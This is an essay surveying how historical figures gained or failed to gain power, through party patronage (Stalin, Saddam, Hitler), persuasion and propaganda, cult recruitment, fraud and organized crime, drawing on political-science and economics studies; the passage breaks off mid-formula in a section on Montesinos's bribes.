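When Stalin died in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became head of the government. He had spent years managing party personnel for Stalin, so he knew better than almost anyone how the system worked. But within days he gave up his place in the Secretariat, because the Central Committee thought it unwise for one man to hold both jobs. Khrushchev took charge of the Secretariat and used it to consolidate his power, according to Archontology's *USSR*.

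In June 1957 most of the Politburo (then called the Presidium) voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do that, and its members, many of whom he had promoted, kept him and threw out his opponents. He later limited how long officials could stay in their posts and split the provincial party organizations in two, which threatened the careers of the people who had saved him. In 1964 the Central Committee accepted his removal. That fits Harris's doubts about personal loyalty.

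### Saddam Hussein

Saddam Hussein rose in a similar way in Iraq, but with more violence. The Ba'ath Party seized power in July 1968, and Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, a general and an older relative of Saddam's, became president. Saddam was 31 and had no military career. He took charge of the party's security organization, put relatives and allies from his home region into the security services, and used the party to watch the army. Officers who might have blocked him lost their posts one after another. Hardan al-Tikriti, a former defence minister, lost his last office in 1970, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait the following year.

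Nadhim Kzar, whom Saddam had chosen to run internal security, tried to use it to seize power himself. In June 1973 he took the defence and interior ministers hostage and planned to have Bakr killed at Baghdad airport. The plan failed when Bakr's plane arrived hours late, and the government soon executed Kzar. If the plane had been on time, Kzar might have taken power instead of Saddam.

Bakr resigned in July 1979, officially because of poor health, and Saddam became president. Six days later he gathered several hundred senior party members in a hall, where a colleague under arrest confessed to a plot with Syria. Guards led away more than 60 people as their names were called, and a special court sentenced 22 to death. Saddam made other party leaders join the firing squads, which bound them to him by shared guilt. He already controlled most of the government, and he used the purge to remove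 colleagues who might still have resisted him.

### Hitler's appointment

Adolf Hitler got into office much faster. His speeches had helped to make the Nazis the largest party in Germany, but they had no majority, and their share of the vote fell from 37% to 33% between July and November 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg, who appointed chancellors, had refused to give Hitler the job. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted to return to government, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, with Papen as his deputy and only two other Nazis in the cabinet.

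Papen expected to corner Hitler within a couple of months. In Patel's interview *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Kotkin describes this pattern in Italy and then in Germany, where traditional conservatives invited the radical right into power because they thought they could control it.

The conservatives had most of the cabinet seats, but the Nazis had the interior ministries of Germany and of Prussia, its largest state, which let Hermann Göring command the Prussian police. He replaced police chiefs and enrolled Nazi stormtroopers as auxiliaries. After an arsonist burned the parliament building in February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. In March parliament let the cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval. Hitler had rivals murdered in June 1934, including some of his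 own allies, and took over the president's powers when Hindenburg died that August.

Hitler disliked desk work and left most of it to others, so enjoying administration can't be essential to becoming a dictator. He, Stalin and Saddam each had an organization that others had built or helped build, and senior allies who could have stopped them early but didn't. But all three succeeded, and plenty of other patient, ruthless and underrated officials must never have risen any further.

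### Why allies don't stop a ruler in time

Zinoviev, Bukharin and Papen were experienced politicians, so it seems strange that they all waited too long. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, helps to explain why. In the model, a dictator can use his position to take power from his allies, who try to deter him by threatening a coup. They go on sharing power as long as the threat stays credible. If he grows too strong for them to threaten, he becomes what Svolik calls an established dictator.

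An example with invented numbers shows how allies can let this happen. Suppose an ally's position is worth 100, and each move by the ruler reduces it by 10. A coup would restore the full 100 if it worked, but the ally would lose everything if it failed. After the first move, a coup has an 80% chance of success, and each later move lowers that chance by 10 percentage points.

| Moves by the ruler | Value of accepting the loss | Expected value of a coup |
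|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |

At every step, accepting the latest loss looks slightly better than a coup, until the ally has nothing left. An ally who foresaw the whole sequence would take the 80% chance at once. But an early move may be a routine transfer of a provincial official, and anyone who rebelled at every transfer would soon lose their friends. This gives an advantage to a ruler whose moves look like routine administration, and to one who seems too limited to plan nine such moves.

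The allies also have to act together. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that a dictator has less reason to consult officers from a divided army, because the officers who bargain with him can't promise that their juniors will obey. The Politburo had a similar problem in the 1920s. Its members could easily have outvoted Stalin, but they would have had to agree on whom they feared most.

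### Loyal deputies and able ones

A ruler whose allies can no longer constrain him still needs people to work for him, and the ablest may be the most dangerous. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in a 2011 paper about dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. In their model, an enemy of the ruler tries to win over the vizier, and an able vizier is better at judging whether the enemy will succeed.

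Suppose the enemy is strong enough to win 30% of the time, and the ruler executes a vizier who backs a losing plot. A vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones faces a 70% chance of death if he switches sides, so he stays loyal. One who can tell will switch only in the 30% of cases where the enemy will win. If strong enemies appear only 5% of the time, the able vizier seldom has reason to switch, and his usefulness may outweigh the risk. Insecure rulers therefore have more reason to prefer mediocre deputies. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) studies a related reason for this preference, that able people have better prospects if the ruler falls.

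In a newer model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the deputy himself may try to seize power. An able deputy is more tempted to try because he would be better at keeping power afterwards, according to their summary in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026). The model predicts that weak rulers will often govern without a deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, and that others will choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent. Gehlbach calls this choice the Molotov Principle in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, after the colleague Stalin kept when he got rid of more brilliant ones. More competent rulers can risk having more competent deputies. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied for years on the very capable İsmet İnönü.

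If these models are right, obvious intelligence can hurt a person's chances in a dictator's inner circle, even though intelligence helps with the work. A clever subordinate would benefit from hiding some of it. Successors often come from that circle, so this is another reason the most powerful people in a dictatorship may not be the most intelligent.

### How often rulers concentrate power

Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded whether dictators between 1946 and 2010 took steps toward personal rule, such as giving offices to loyalists, taking personal control of the security services or purging officers. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used these data to study the order in which 466 dictators took the steps. About 80% took at least one. But of the 209 who began with a single step to control the party or civilian government, 153 never took a second step of that kind.

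Dictators usually began by appointing loyalists, in the armed forces as well as in civilian government. The table shows the most common first steps toward controlling the armed forces.

| First step | Dictators | Average years in office |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | 139 | 9.3 |
| Loyal appointments and control of the security services | 46 | 12.5 |
| Loyal appointments and purges | 43 | 8.9 |
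| Control of the security services | 42 | 11.5 |
| A new paramilitary force | 10 | 12.5 |
| Purges | 7 | 3.7 |

Only seven dictators started with purges alone, and they didn't last long. The 29 whose second step was a purge stayed in office for 16 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges work better later, which matches Stalin's career. But part of the difference arises because the second group purged about six years after their first step, so a dictator who fell sooner couldn't be counted in it. The same problem affects the comparison with the 93 who took no steps, most of whom were in office only briefly.

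The data also start only once someone rules, so they can't show how many officials tried to rise like Stalin and failed. They probably miss quieter kinds of patronage too. Leonid Brezhnev, the longest-serving dictator with no recorded steps, held Stalin's old office for 18 years and gave many senior posts to old associates from Ukraine.

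## How far persuasion carried demagogues and cult leaders

The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor would have had little reason to deal with him if his party hadn't won a third of the vote. People often attribute those votes to his speeches, and the speeches' success to his charisma, a word that covers at least three different effects. A leader may change people's minds, bring together people who already agree but have never acted together, or bind existing followers so that they obey more and find it harder to leave.

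The effects are easy to confuse because any of them can draw a large crowd. If 3% of a country's 40 million voters already hold an extreme view, a speaker who brings them all together has 1.2 million followers without changing anyone's mind. Finding out whether a speaker changes minds requires comparing people who heard the speeches with similar people who didn't.

### Hitler's speeches

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They looked at how much the Nazi vote changed in counties within ten kilometres of a speech.

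Hitler tended to speak in populous places, where the Nazi vote was growing more slowly, so comparing the counties he visited with the rest of Germany would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, using factors such as its number of voters, its distance from an airfield and whether Hitler had been there before. They then matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit. They left out unvisited counties close to a visited one, because their residents might have travelled to hear him.

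In most elections, the difference between the places Hitler visited and those he didn't was less than 1% of eligible voters either way, and could easily have been due to chance. Between 1930 and July 1932 the Nazi vote doubled, but it grew slightly less in the places he visited. He clearly benefited only in the presidential runoff of April 1932, when President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and stayed at home while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. The appearances gained him one or two percentage points near the places where he spoke, according to Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, but he still lost by 53% to 37%.

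This method can detect only local effects. If a speech by Hitler in Hamburg impressed newspaper readers all over Germany, the Nazi vote would have risen both in counties he visited and in those he didn't. Selb and Munzert doubt that this happened much, because most newspapers were regional and coverage of Hitler was mostly hostile. They also found no sign that the party's local organization grew faster after his visits, although their membership data are too sparse to show a short-lived jump.

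Ordinary party work may have won the Nazis more votes than Hitler's speeches did. Selb and Munzert cite an earlier study of communities in Hesse where Hitler didn't speak. The Nazi vote rose more in those with more party events, though the party may have held more events where it was already gaining. *Going Viral* (2025) reports that Nazi marches through Hamburg raised the party's average support, though some areas turned against it after seeing them.

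The state of the economy also seems to have mattered more than the speaker. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 18.3% in September 1930, after the Depression had begun, and Hitler was presumably about as good a speaker both times. The comparison is imperfect because Prussia, where most Germans lived, banned him from speaking in public until after the 1928 election. But the party's vote fell in the autumn of 1932, at the end of his busiest year of campaigning.

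Hitler's speaking gave him more power inside the Nazi Party than outside it. By 1921 the party depended on the crowds he drew, so when he resigned that July, the other leaders gave him almost unlimited authority over it to get him back. The party had only a few thousand members then, and it didn't win many votes until 1930.

### Radio in Germany and America

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used two sudden changes in what German radio stations broadcast. Until 1929, the stations carried almost no politics. From then until January 1933, governments used them to promote their own side and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler took control of the stations when he became chancellor that month, and spoke on them 16 times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election.

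The study compares districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, allowing for differences in population, occupation, religion and earlier voting. Adena and colleagues confirmed that signal strength had no significant connection with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

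Radio held the Nazis back while their opponents controlled it, and helped them once they took it over. By then Hitler was already chancellor, and his police were arresting Communist leaders. He gained control of radio by taking office, so it can't explain how he got there.

Radio also seems to have been better at bringing people into the party than at winning votes. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the people who joined in the first months of Nazi control to radio propaganda. But joining the ruling party could help a person's career, so some of them may have learned from the radio which side was winning, without changing their political views.

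Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, attracted 30 million radio listeners a week in the 1930s without controlling any government. His broadcasts mixed populism, anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first but was campaigning against him by the 1936 election. Wang compared places where the terrain happened to make the signal stronger or weaker. One standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by about two percentage points (Sciencenews, *Tianyi Wang*). The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after the broadcasts ended.

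Researchers often express such results as a persuasion rate, roughly the share of an audience that a message persuades to act differently. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's rate at about 28%, compared with 6 to 20% in most studies of news media.

| Broadcasts | Message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| German government radio, 1930 | Don't vote for extremists | 37% |
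| Coughlin, 1936 | Don't vote for Roosevelt | 28% |
| Fox News | Vote Republican | 11% |
| Nazi radio, March 1933 | Vote for the Nazis | 10% |

The two highest rates are for messages against somebody. This makes sense, because a listener can act on such a message by voting for anyone else or by not voting. The German rates are rough, since they assume four voters for every radio subscription. The Nazis also aimed their 1933 campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

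Even a persuasion rate of 28% may not be enough to win an election. If a quarter of voters listened to Coughlin, and 28% of the listeners who would have voted for Roosevelt abandoned him, Roosevelt lost 7% of his votes. He still won 61% of the vote and 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin had also helped launch a new party and had promised nine million votes for its candidate, William Lemke, who got fewer than 900,000. *Charles Coughlin* (Finn, 2016) describes the effort as a spectacular failure.

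Coughlin also depended on people who could silence him. By 1940 most stations had dropped him after the broadcasters' association restricted the sale of airtime to controversial speakers. In 1942 his archbishop ordered him to stop everything except his work as a priest, as Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts. Coughlin obeyed because the archbishop could have had him removed from the priesthood.

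Some evidence suggests that propaganda mainly strengthens what people are already inclined to believe. Adena and colleagues studied Nazi radio broadcasts later in the 1930s, and measured local hostility to Jews by anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and by early deportations, which often followed denunciations by neighbours. Radio increased both measures in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as those where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death, and reduced them in towns that had had a Jewish community then but no massacre. The broadcasts must have changed some minds, in opposite directions in the two kinds of town, because merely telling people that they could now attack Jews safely should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

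### How a cult recruits

Cult leaders ask for much more than a vote, and some get it. In the 1970s many people concluded that cults had a brainwashing technique that hardly anyone could resist. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this idea on the Moonies, members of the Unification Church, whose founder, Sun Myung Moon, claimed to be the Messiah.

Sociologists have traditionally described conversion as a "funneling" process, according to Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*. In the Unification Church it went roughly like this:

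1. **Contact.** Members approached young people in the street and invited them to a talk or a meal. In parts of California they often hid which group they belonged to.
2. **Filtering.** Most people refused or lost interest, so those who remained were unusually curious, lonely or idealistic.
3. **Isolation.** Guests went to a residential workshop, where members showered them with attention and, according to The Spectator (1984), never left them alone.
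4. **Rising commitment.** A guest who stayed might go on to a longer workshop, move into a centre and then work full time for the movement. Moon eventually chose a husband or wife for many members.
5. **Control of exit.** By then, leaving could mean losing a home, a job, friends and a marriage.

*Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse* similarly describes joining an abusive group as a series of small decisions that each bring a person closer to the group's authority. The leader never has to persuade anyone to hand over their whole life at once.

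Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. She reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. About 4% of the original guests were full-time members after two years, according to The Spectator. Among everyone who had ever visited a centre, the figure was under one in 200, according to Wikipedia's article on Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*.

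These numbers are hard to reconcile with irresistible brainwashing. The movement had first suggested the study to Barker, and campaigners against cults accused her of being too friendly to it. But she had independent funding and a list of the British members, and sympathy is unlikely to have distorted her count of who stayed. An American study of 104 potential recruits found much the same. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, adds that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members whose families had paid someone to kidnap them and talk them out of their faith. These former members condemned the movement much more harshly than those who had left on their own.

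Still, 4% is a large share of guests to give up their careers after a workshop, and few political speeches have nearly as much effect. The workshops probably influenced guests who were already open to the message, but Barker's figures show that few guests were, and that the movement had trouble keeping them.

High turnover limits a movement's size however hard it recruits. If 100 people join each year and stay for two years on average, membership levels off at 200. The Unification Church had fewer than 150 members in Britain when many people believed it had tens or even hundreds of thousands.

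Some groups keep people by making it painful to leave. Former Jehovah's Witnesses in *Grieving the Living* describe how relatives and friends shunned them. This can hold people who no longer believe, but it gives the leader no power over anyone who never joined. It also doesn't always work on people born into a movement. Barker later found that most of the first generation of children raised in the Unification Church had left.

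### Peoples Temple

Jim Jones, a minister from Indiana, founded Peoples Temple in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. He preached racial equality and socialism, and the Temple cared for old people and drug addicts. It claimed 20,000 members but probably had no more than 5,000. Many members gave it their homes and their pension cheques.

Jones had the most power outside the Temple when he put his followers to work for a politician. In 1975 Temple members campaigned for George Moscone, who narrowly won the San Francisco mayoral election. Moscone appointed Jones to the city's housing authority, and Jones soon became its chairman. A few thousand disciplined volunteers can matter a great deal in a close local election, even if they persuade hardly anyone to join their group.

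He couldn't protect that position from criticism. In 1977, as a magazine prepared to publish former members' accounts of beatings and fraud, Jones left for Guyana. About 1,000 followers lived with him in Jonestown, a jungle settlement where he held their passports and armed guards watched them. In November 1978 the American congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and more than a dozen residents asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip. Within hours Jones and more than 900 followers were dead, most of them from poison.

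By the end, Jim Jones was using force as well as persuasion at Jonestown, which people often cite as proof that a leader can talk followers into anything. He had spent years binding these people to him, and some of them died willingly. Barker notes that the community had rehearsed the suicide ritual several times. But nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and adults poisoned the youngest children first. The others had armed guards around them and nowhere to go.

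### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher, founded the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s. He had never been to university, but he recruited many people who had, including chemists, engineers, doctors, a physicist and a graduate student in virology. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and claimed some 30,000 more in Russia. More than 1,000 of the Japanese members had given Aum their property and moved into its compounds. Aum also earned money from religious fees and a chain of computer shops, and estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to about a billion.

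Asahara had extreme control over committed members. On his orders, some of them murdered a member who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. But he had almost no appeal to the general public. In February 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all lost. Asahara got 1,783 votes in a Tokyo district where hundreds of thousands of people voted.

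Aum then put much more of its money and talent into weapons. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but it made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than 20 people with it in two attacks, one in 1994 and one on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Police raided its compounds two days after the second attack and arrested Asahara that May. He had built an organization that could commit mass murder, but it had no means of governing Japan or resisting its police.

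### Why a few movements grew much larger

Asahara and Jones had deep control over small groups partly because they demanded so much. Few people will hand over their savings and stop seeing their families, and a group that demands this alarms everyone else. The Nazi party asked very little of most supporters. It won 13.7 million votes in July 1932, when it had only about 400,000 stormtroopers.

The Nazis also had advantages that no cult leader had. Millions of Germans were out of work, and many had lost faith in the established parties and in democracy itself. Selb and Munzert think these conditions explain the party's success better than Hitler's oratory does. The party had branches across the country to turn discontent into votes. Adena and colleagues note that some rich industrialists gave it money because they feared higher taxes. Conservative politicians then gave Hitler an office that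 came with control of police and radio stations.

Coughlin also spoke to a country in the Depression, and his audience was enormous. But his party was less than five months old on election day, and Roosevelt had a national organization and had already done a good deal for the unemployed. One comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most. Angry supporters, local branches and rich backers don't guarantee success either, since plenty of movements that had them failed.

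### Has anyone won power by persuasion alone?

No one has clearly taken control of a state by persuasion alone. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini may have come closest. He spent more than 14 years in exile from Iran, without an army or a government post, while supporters smuggled his sermons into the country on cassette tapes. In 1978 millions of Iranians marched against the Shah, and strikes shut down much of the oil industry. The army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and Khomeini's side took over.

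Khomeini was already one of the highest-ranking clerics in the country, so many believers thought they had a duty to follow him. Thousands of mosques could copy tapes of his sermons and organize marches against the Shah. Many Iranians also hated the Shah for reasons of their own. Khomeini's sermons probably did more to unite the Shah's opponents behind him than to turn people against the Shah.

In a democracy, persuasion can lead to office more directly. Volodymyr Zelensky, a comedian who had never held public office, won 73% of the vote in the second round of Ukraine's 2019 presidential election. He was already famous for playing a president in a television series on a billionaire's channel. He mostly had to persuade voters, because the army and the civil service would have accepted either candidate's victory, as they did his.

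A persuader may not need a mass audience if a few powerful people listen. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with no official post, convinced the Russian empress Alexandra that his prayers could help her son, who had haemophilia. She passed his advice on to the tsar, and by 1916 this gave him influence over the choice of government ministers. His influence depended entirely on the imperial couple. He had made enemies among the nobility, and a group of them murdered him that December.

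## Fraud and organized crime as ways to gain resources

A persuasive person can get a great deal of money by lying. Bernard Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried each took billions of dollars from people who trusted them, and both lost everything soon after too many of those people asked for their money back.

### Madoff and Bankman-Fried

Madoff owned a genuine and respected stockbroking firm in New York and had chaired the Nasdaq stock market. He also claimed to invest money for private clients and reported steady gains of 10% a year or more. In fact, he left their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from other clients' deposits. This is a Ponzi scheme, named after Charles Ponzi, who ran one in Boston in 1920.

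Most clients trusted Madoff because someone they knew already did. Friends recommended him at charities and country clubs, and investment funds with good reputations made him seem trustworthy by passing their customers' money to him. From 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, that Madoff's returns were implausible. The SEC examined Madoff's firm several times but never properly checked with outsiders whether his trades had taken place.

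Bankman-Fried studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked as a trader before founding Alameda Research, a trading firm, and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Well-known venture capital firms invested in FTX, celebrities advertised it, and he testified to Congress about how to regulate the industry. Meanwhile, Alameda was spending FTX customers' deposits on its own trades and investments.

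| | Madoff | Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken | Nearly $20 billion in deposits (clients thought they had about $65 billion) | About $8 billion from customers and $3 billion from investors and lenders |
| Duration | Since at least the early 1990s | About three years |
| What exposed it | Clients tried to withdraw about $7 billion in the 2008 financial crisis | A leaked balance sheet set off a rush of withdrawals in November 2022 |
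| Prison sentence | 150 years | 25 years |

Bankman-Fried came closer to turning the money into political power. Prosecutors said he used more than $100 million of customers' money for donations before the 2022 American elections. The donations helped him meet politicians and regulators, but police arrested him a month after FTX collapsed.

Madoff's fraud lasted several times as long as Bankman-Fried's, although Madoff had been an unremarkable student and Bankman-Fried was much better at mathematics than most people. Two cases can't show how much intelligence helps a fraudster, but Madoff's decades of standing in his industry probably protected him more than cleverness would have.

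### Why the debts outrun the deposits

Suppose a fraudster promises returns of 10% a year and invests nothing. Clients deposit $100 million at the start of every year and withdraw only their promised gains at the end. The fraudster spends none of the money.

| Year | New deposits | Gains paid out | Cash left | Owed to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million |
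| 5 | $100 million | $50 million | $350 million | $500 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $100 million | $450 million | $1,000 million |
| 15 | $100 million | $150 million | $300 million | $1,500 million |
| 19 | $100 million | $190 million | $0 | $1,900 million |

After the tenth year, more money goes out than comes in, and none is left after the nineteenth. If the clients had instead left their gains in their accounts, the fraudster would still have $1.9 billion in cash but would owe $5.6 billion, because the gains compound.

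Changing how much clients withdraw doesn't solve the problem. If *B* is the total owed, *r* is the promised return and *g* is the rate at which *B* is growing, then each year

deposits − withdrawals = (*g* − *r*)*B*

The fraudster therefore takes in more cash than he pays out only while the total owed grows faster than the promised return. At 10% a year, a debt of $1 billion becomes $17 billion in 30 years and $117 billion in 50. Eventually he can't find enough new clients, or a recession makes existing ones withdraw their money. He could avoid this if he were able to earn 10% a year honestly, but then he would have little need for the fraud.

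FTX failed for a simpler reason. It had promised most of its customers no return, but it owed them billions more than it could pay at short notice. It could keep operating as long as few of them withdrew. Then a leaked balance sheet showed that much of the wealth of its sister firm, Alameda, consisted of a token that FTX itself had created. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holding of the token, and customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days.

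### Why criminal firms stay small

A drug dealer or illegal bookmaker sells something that customers want, so the business doesn't have to collapse as a Ponzi scheme does, but it has trouble growing. The economist Peter Reuter (1983), in *Organization of Illegal Markets*, traced this to the threat of police action and to contracts that no court will enforce. He gave a fuller account in a 1985 essay for the National Institute of Justice, *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, which builds on his research with Jonathan Rubinstein on illegal gambling and moneylending in New York in the 1970s. They found many small, short-lived businesses, although officials widely believed that large criminal groups controlled such markets. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed, because it couldn't identify and coerce all its competitors.

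Employees are a major danger to the owner of a criminal business, since police can offer an arrested employee leniency in return for information. Suppose that each employee who could identify the owner has a 2% chance per year of informing. The chance that nobody informs in a year is 82% with ten such employees, but only 13% with 100. Owners can pay extra for loyalty or threaten people who might inform. But threats also cost money, because an owner can't be certain who informed, and innocent employees want higher pay for the risk of being punished by mistake. Reliable staff are also scarce. An undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery said he had stood out just by turning up on time.

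Criminal businesses also have trouble borrowing. They have no audited accounts to show a lender. The lender can't go to court to seize the borrower's property, and may lose the money if the borrower goes to prison. Reuter thinks this may be the most important limit on growth, because the business has to expand out of its own profits. A lawful founder can use early success to raise money from strangers, while a criminal who becomes well known may frighten competitors but also attracts the police.

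Some criminal organizations do employ thousands of people. According to Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, these organizations have traditionally got around such limits by working with politicians, officials and legitimate businesses. The American Mafia had long-standing arrangements with the political machines that ran many cities, and lost much of its power after those machines broke down and federal prosecutors went after it. Organized crime as a whole also takes in less money than many people imagine. Reuter and Tonry cite a United Nations estimate, which they consider generous, of $900 billion a year worldwide for organized crime of all kinds. That is less than the combined revenue of eight companies the size of the world's fiftieth largest.

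### What a drug gang and the Mafia paid

Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, studied the accounts of a Chicago gang. They found that members on average earned somewhat more than they could have in lawful jobs, but not nearly enough to make up for the danger. Someone who stayed for all four years that the accounts covered had about a one in four chance of being killed. Pay was very unequal, and members seem to have joined mainly in the hope of reaching the top. Levitt's later book *Freakonomics* gives the leader's pay as about $66 an hour and that of the ordinary street sellers as $3.30, which was below the minimum wage.

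Some drug dealing pays better. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, found that people in the drug trade in Managua, Nicaragua, earned much more than the median local wage. He attributes this partly to the trade being less centralized there. But even the Chicago leader made only roughly $100,000 a year, about what a successful professional earns.

Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni (2016), in *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations*, studied whether schooling helped members of the American Mafia. They searched the 1940 census for 712 men whom the Federal Bureau of Narcotics had listed as mobsters in 1960, and found 414. They compared those who were of working age and out of prison with men of similar age who lived on the same block.

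The mobsters had about one year less schooling than their neighbours, but each extra year went with 7.5 to 8.5% more income for them, almost as much as the 9 to 10% for their neighbours. The return was about three times as high for mobsters whose crimes involved running a business, such as bookmaking or loansharking, as for those in violent crimes. *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (University of Essex, 2016) estimates the return for these "business criminals" at 16% per year of schooling.

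These mobsters probably underreported their earnings to the census, since they reported about 20% less income than their neighbours but owned houses worth about 10% more. If they all hid the same share of their income, this wouldn't affect the estimated percentage gain from schooling, and a measure based on housing also showed a gain. Campaniello and her colleagues couldn't separate the effect of schooling from that of ability, so some of the gain may have gone to men who were cleverer, but that hardly weakens the evidence that intelligence helps. The result suggests that abilities which help people in lawful business also help in the more complicated kinds of crime.

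### Criminals nobody caught

Records of fraud mostly leave out people who got away with it, so fraud looks less successful than it is. This is the opposite of the bias in history books, which mostly leave out people who tried to gain power and failed. Fraud records probably also make criminals look less able than they are. In the Mafia data, the 32 mobsters who were in prison in 1940 averaged 6.8 years of schooling, compared with 7.7 for those outside, which gives a rough idea of this effect.

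The bias should be small for Ponzi schemes as large as Madoff's, because withdrawals eventually exceed the money coming in and the scheme collapses. It could be large for people who take money, make a successful bet with it and put it back. Bankman-Fried might have become one of them. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in November 2022, partly because FTX's investments had risen in value. If they had risen a year or two earlier, he might still be regarded as a brilliant founder.

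Some of the evidence has the opposite bias. The Bureau's list left out mobsters who died before 1960 and probably included too many with good connections, so it may make a Mafia career look better than it usually was. Famous frauds are also much larger than typical ones.

### Pablo Escobar

Pablo Escobar had far more money than any Chicago gang leader and used it to seek political power directly. His group in Medellín, Colombia, dominated the cocaine trade in the 1980s, and *Forbes* put him on its list of billionaires. He built houses and football pitches for the poor, and in 1982 he won election as an alternate member of Colombia's Congress. But the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him as a drug trafficker, and Escobar had to leave politics. Gunmen working for the traffickers murdered Lara in April 1984.

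Escobar then used violence to stop Colombia from sending traffickers to the United States for trial. His organization killed judges, police officers and a leading presidential candidate, and in 1989 its bomb on an airliner killed more than 100 people. In 1991 a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombian citizens. Escobar surrendered on the day its drafters approved the ban, and moved into a comfortable prison built to suit him.

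Violence and bribery had thus given him something close to a veto over one policy, which is more political power than most rich people ever have, but he couldn't keep it. When the government tried to move him to a stricter prison in 1992, he escaped, and police shot him dead in December 1993. Reuter and Tonry attribute the end of his cartel to American pressure, a police crackdown, the government's determination, and the army's involvement in response to the cartel's challenge to the state. Rival traffickers also helped hunt him. A quieter criminal might have kept his fortune for longer, but attacking the state gave the government a reason to do almost anything to destroy him.

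### Vladimiro Montesinos

Vladimiro Montesinos is the strongest counterexample, because he used bribery and blackmail to run much of Peru for years. The army had expelled him on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and in the 1980s he worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. When Alberto Fujimori, a newcomer without a real party or allies in the army, won the presidency in 1990, Montesinos became his adviser and took charge of the intelligence service. He used to boast that Fujimori was "completely malleable".

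Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what he paid from 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

| | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
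| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 of the 69 opposition members |
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Television owners | $500,000–1,500,000 at large channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

Montesinos paid about 100 times as much to bribe a television owner as to bribe a judge or politician, partly because he could make politicians compete for his bribes. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, and many opposition members were willing to take bribes. Montesinos paid 12 of them to change sides, two more than he needed, so none could hold out for a higher price. Each television owner could demand a lot because one popular channel could expose Montesinos even if he had bought all the others.

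McMillan and Zoido also think that television mattered more. Citizens can bring down a government if enough of them act together, but few will take the risk unless they expect others to join them. A scandal on television tells everyone about the crime and also lets everyone know that the others have heard. If *V*(*M*, *J*) is the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (*M* = 1 if he does, 0 if not) and the judges (*J*, likewise), their claim is that

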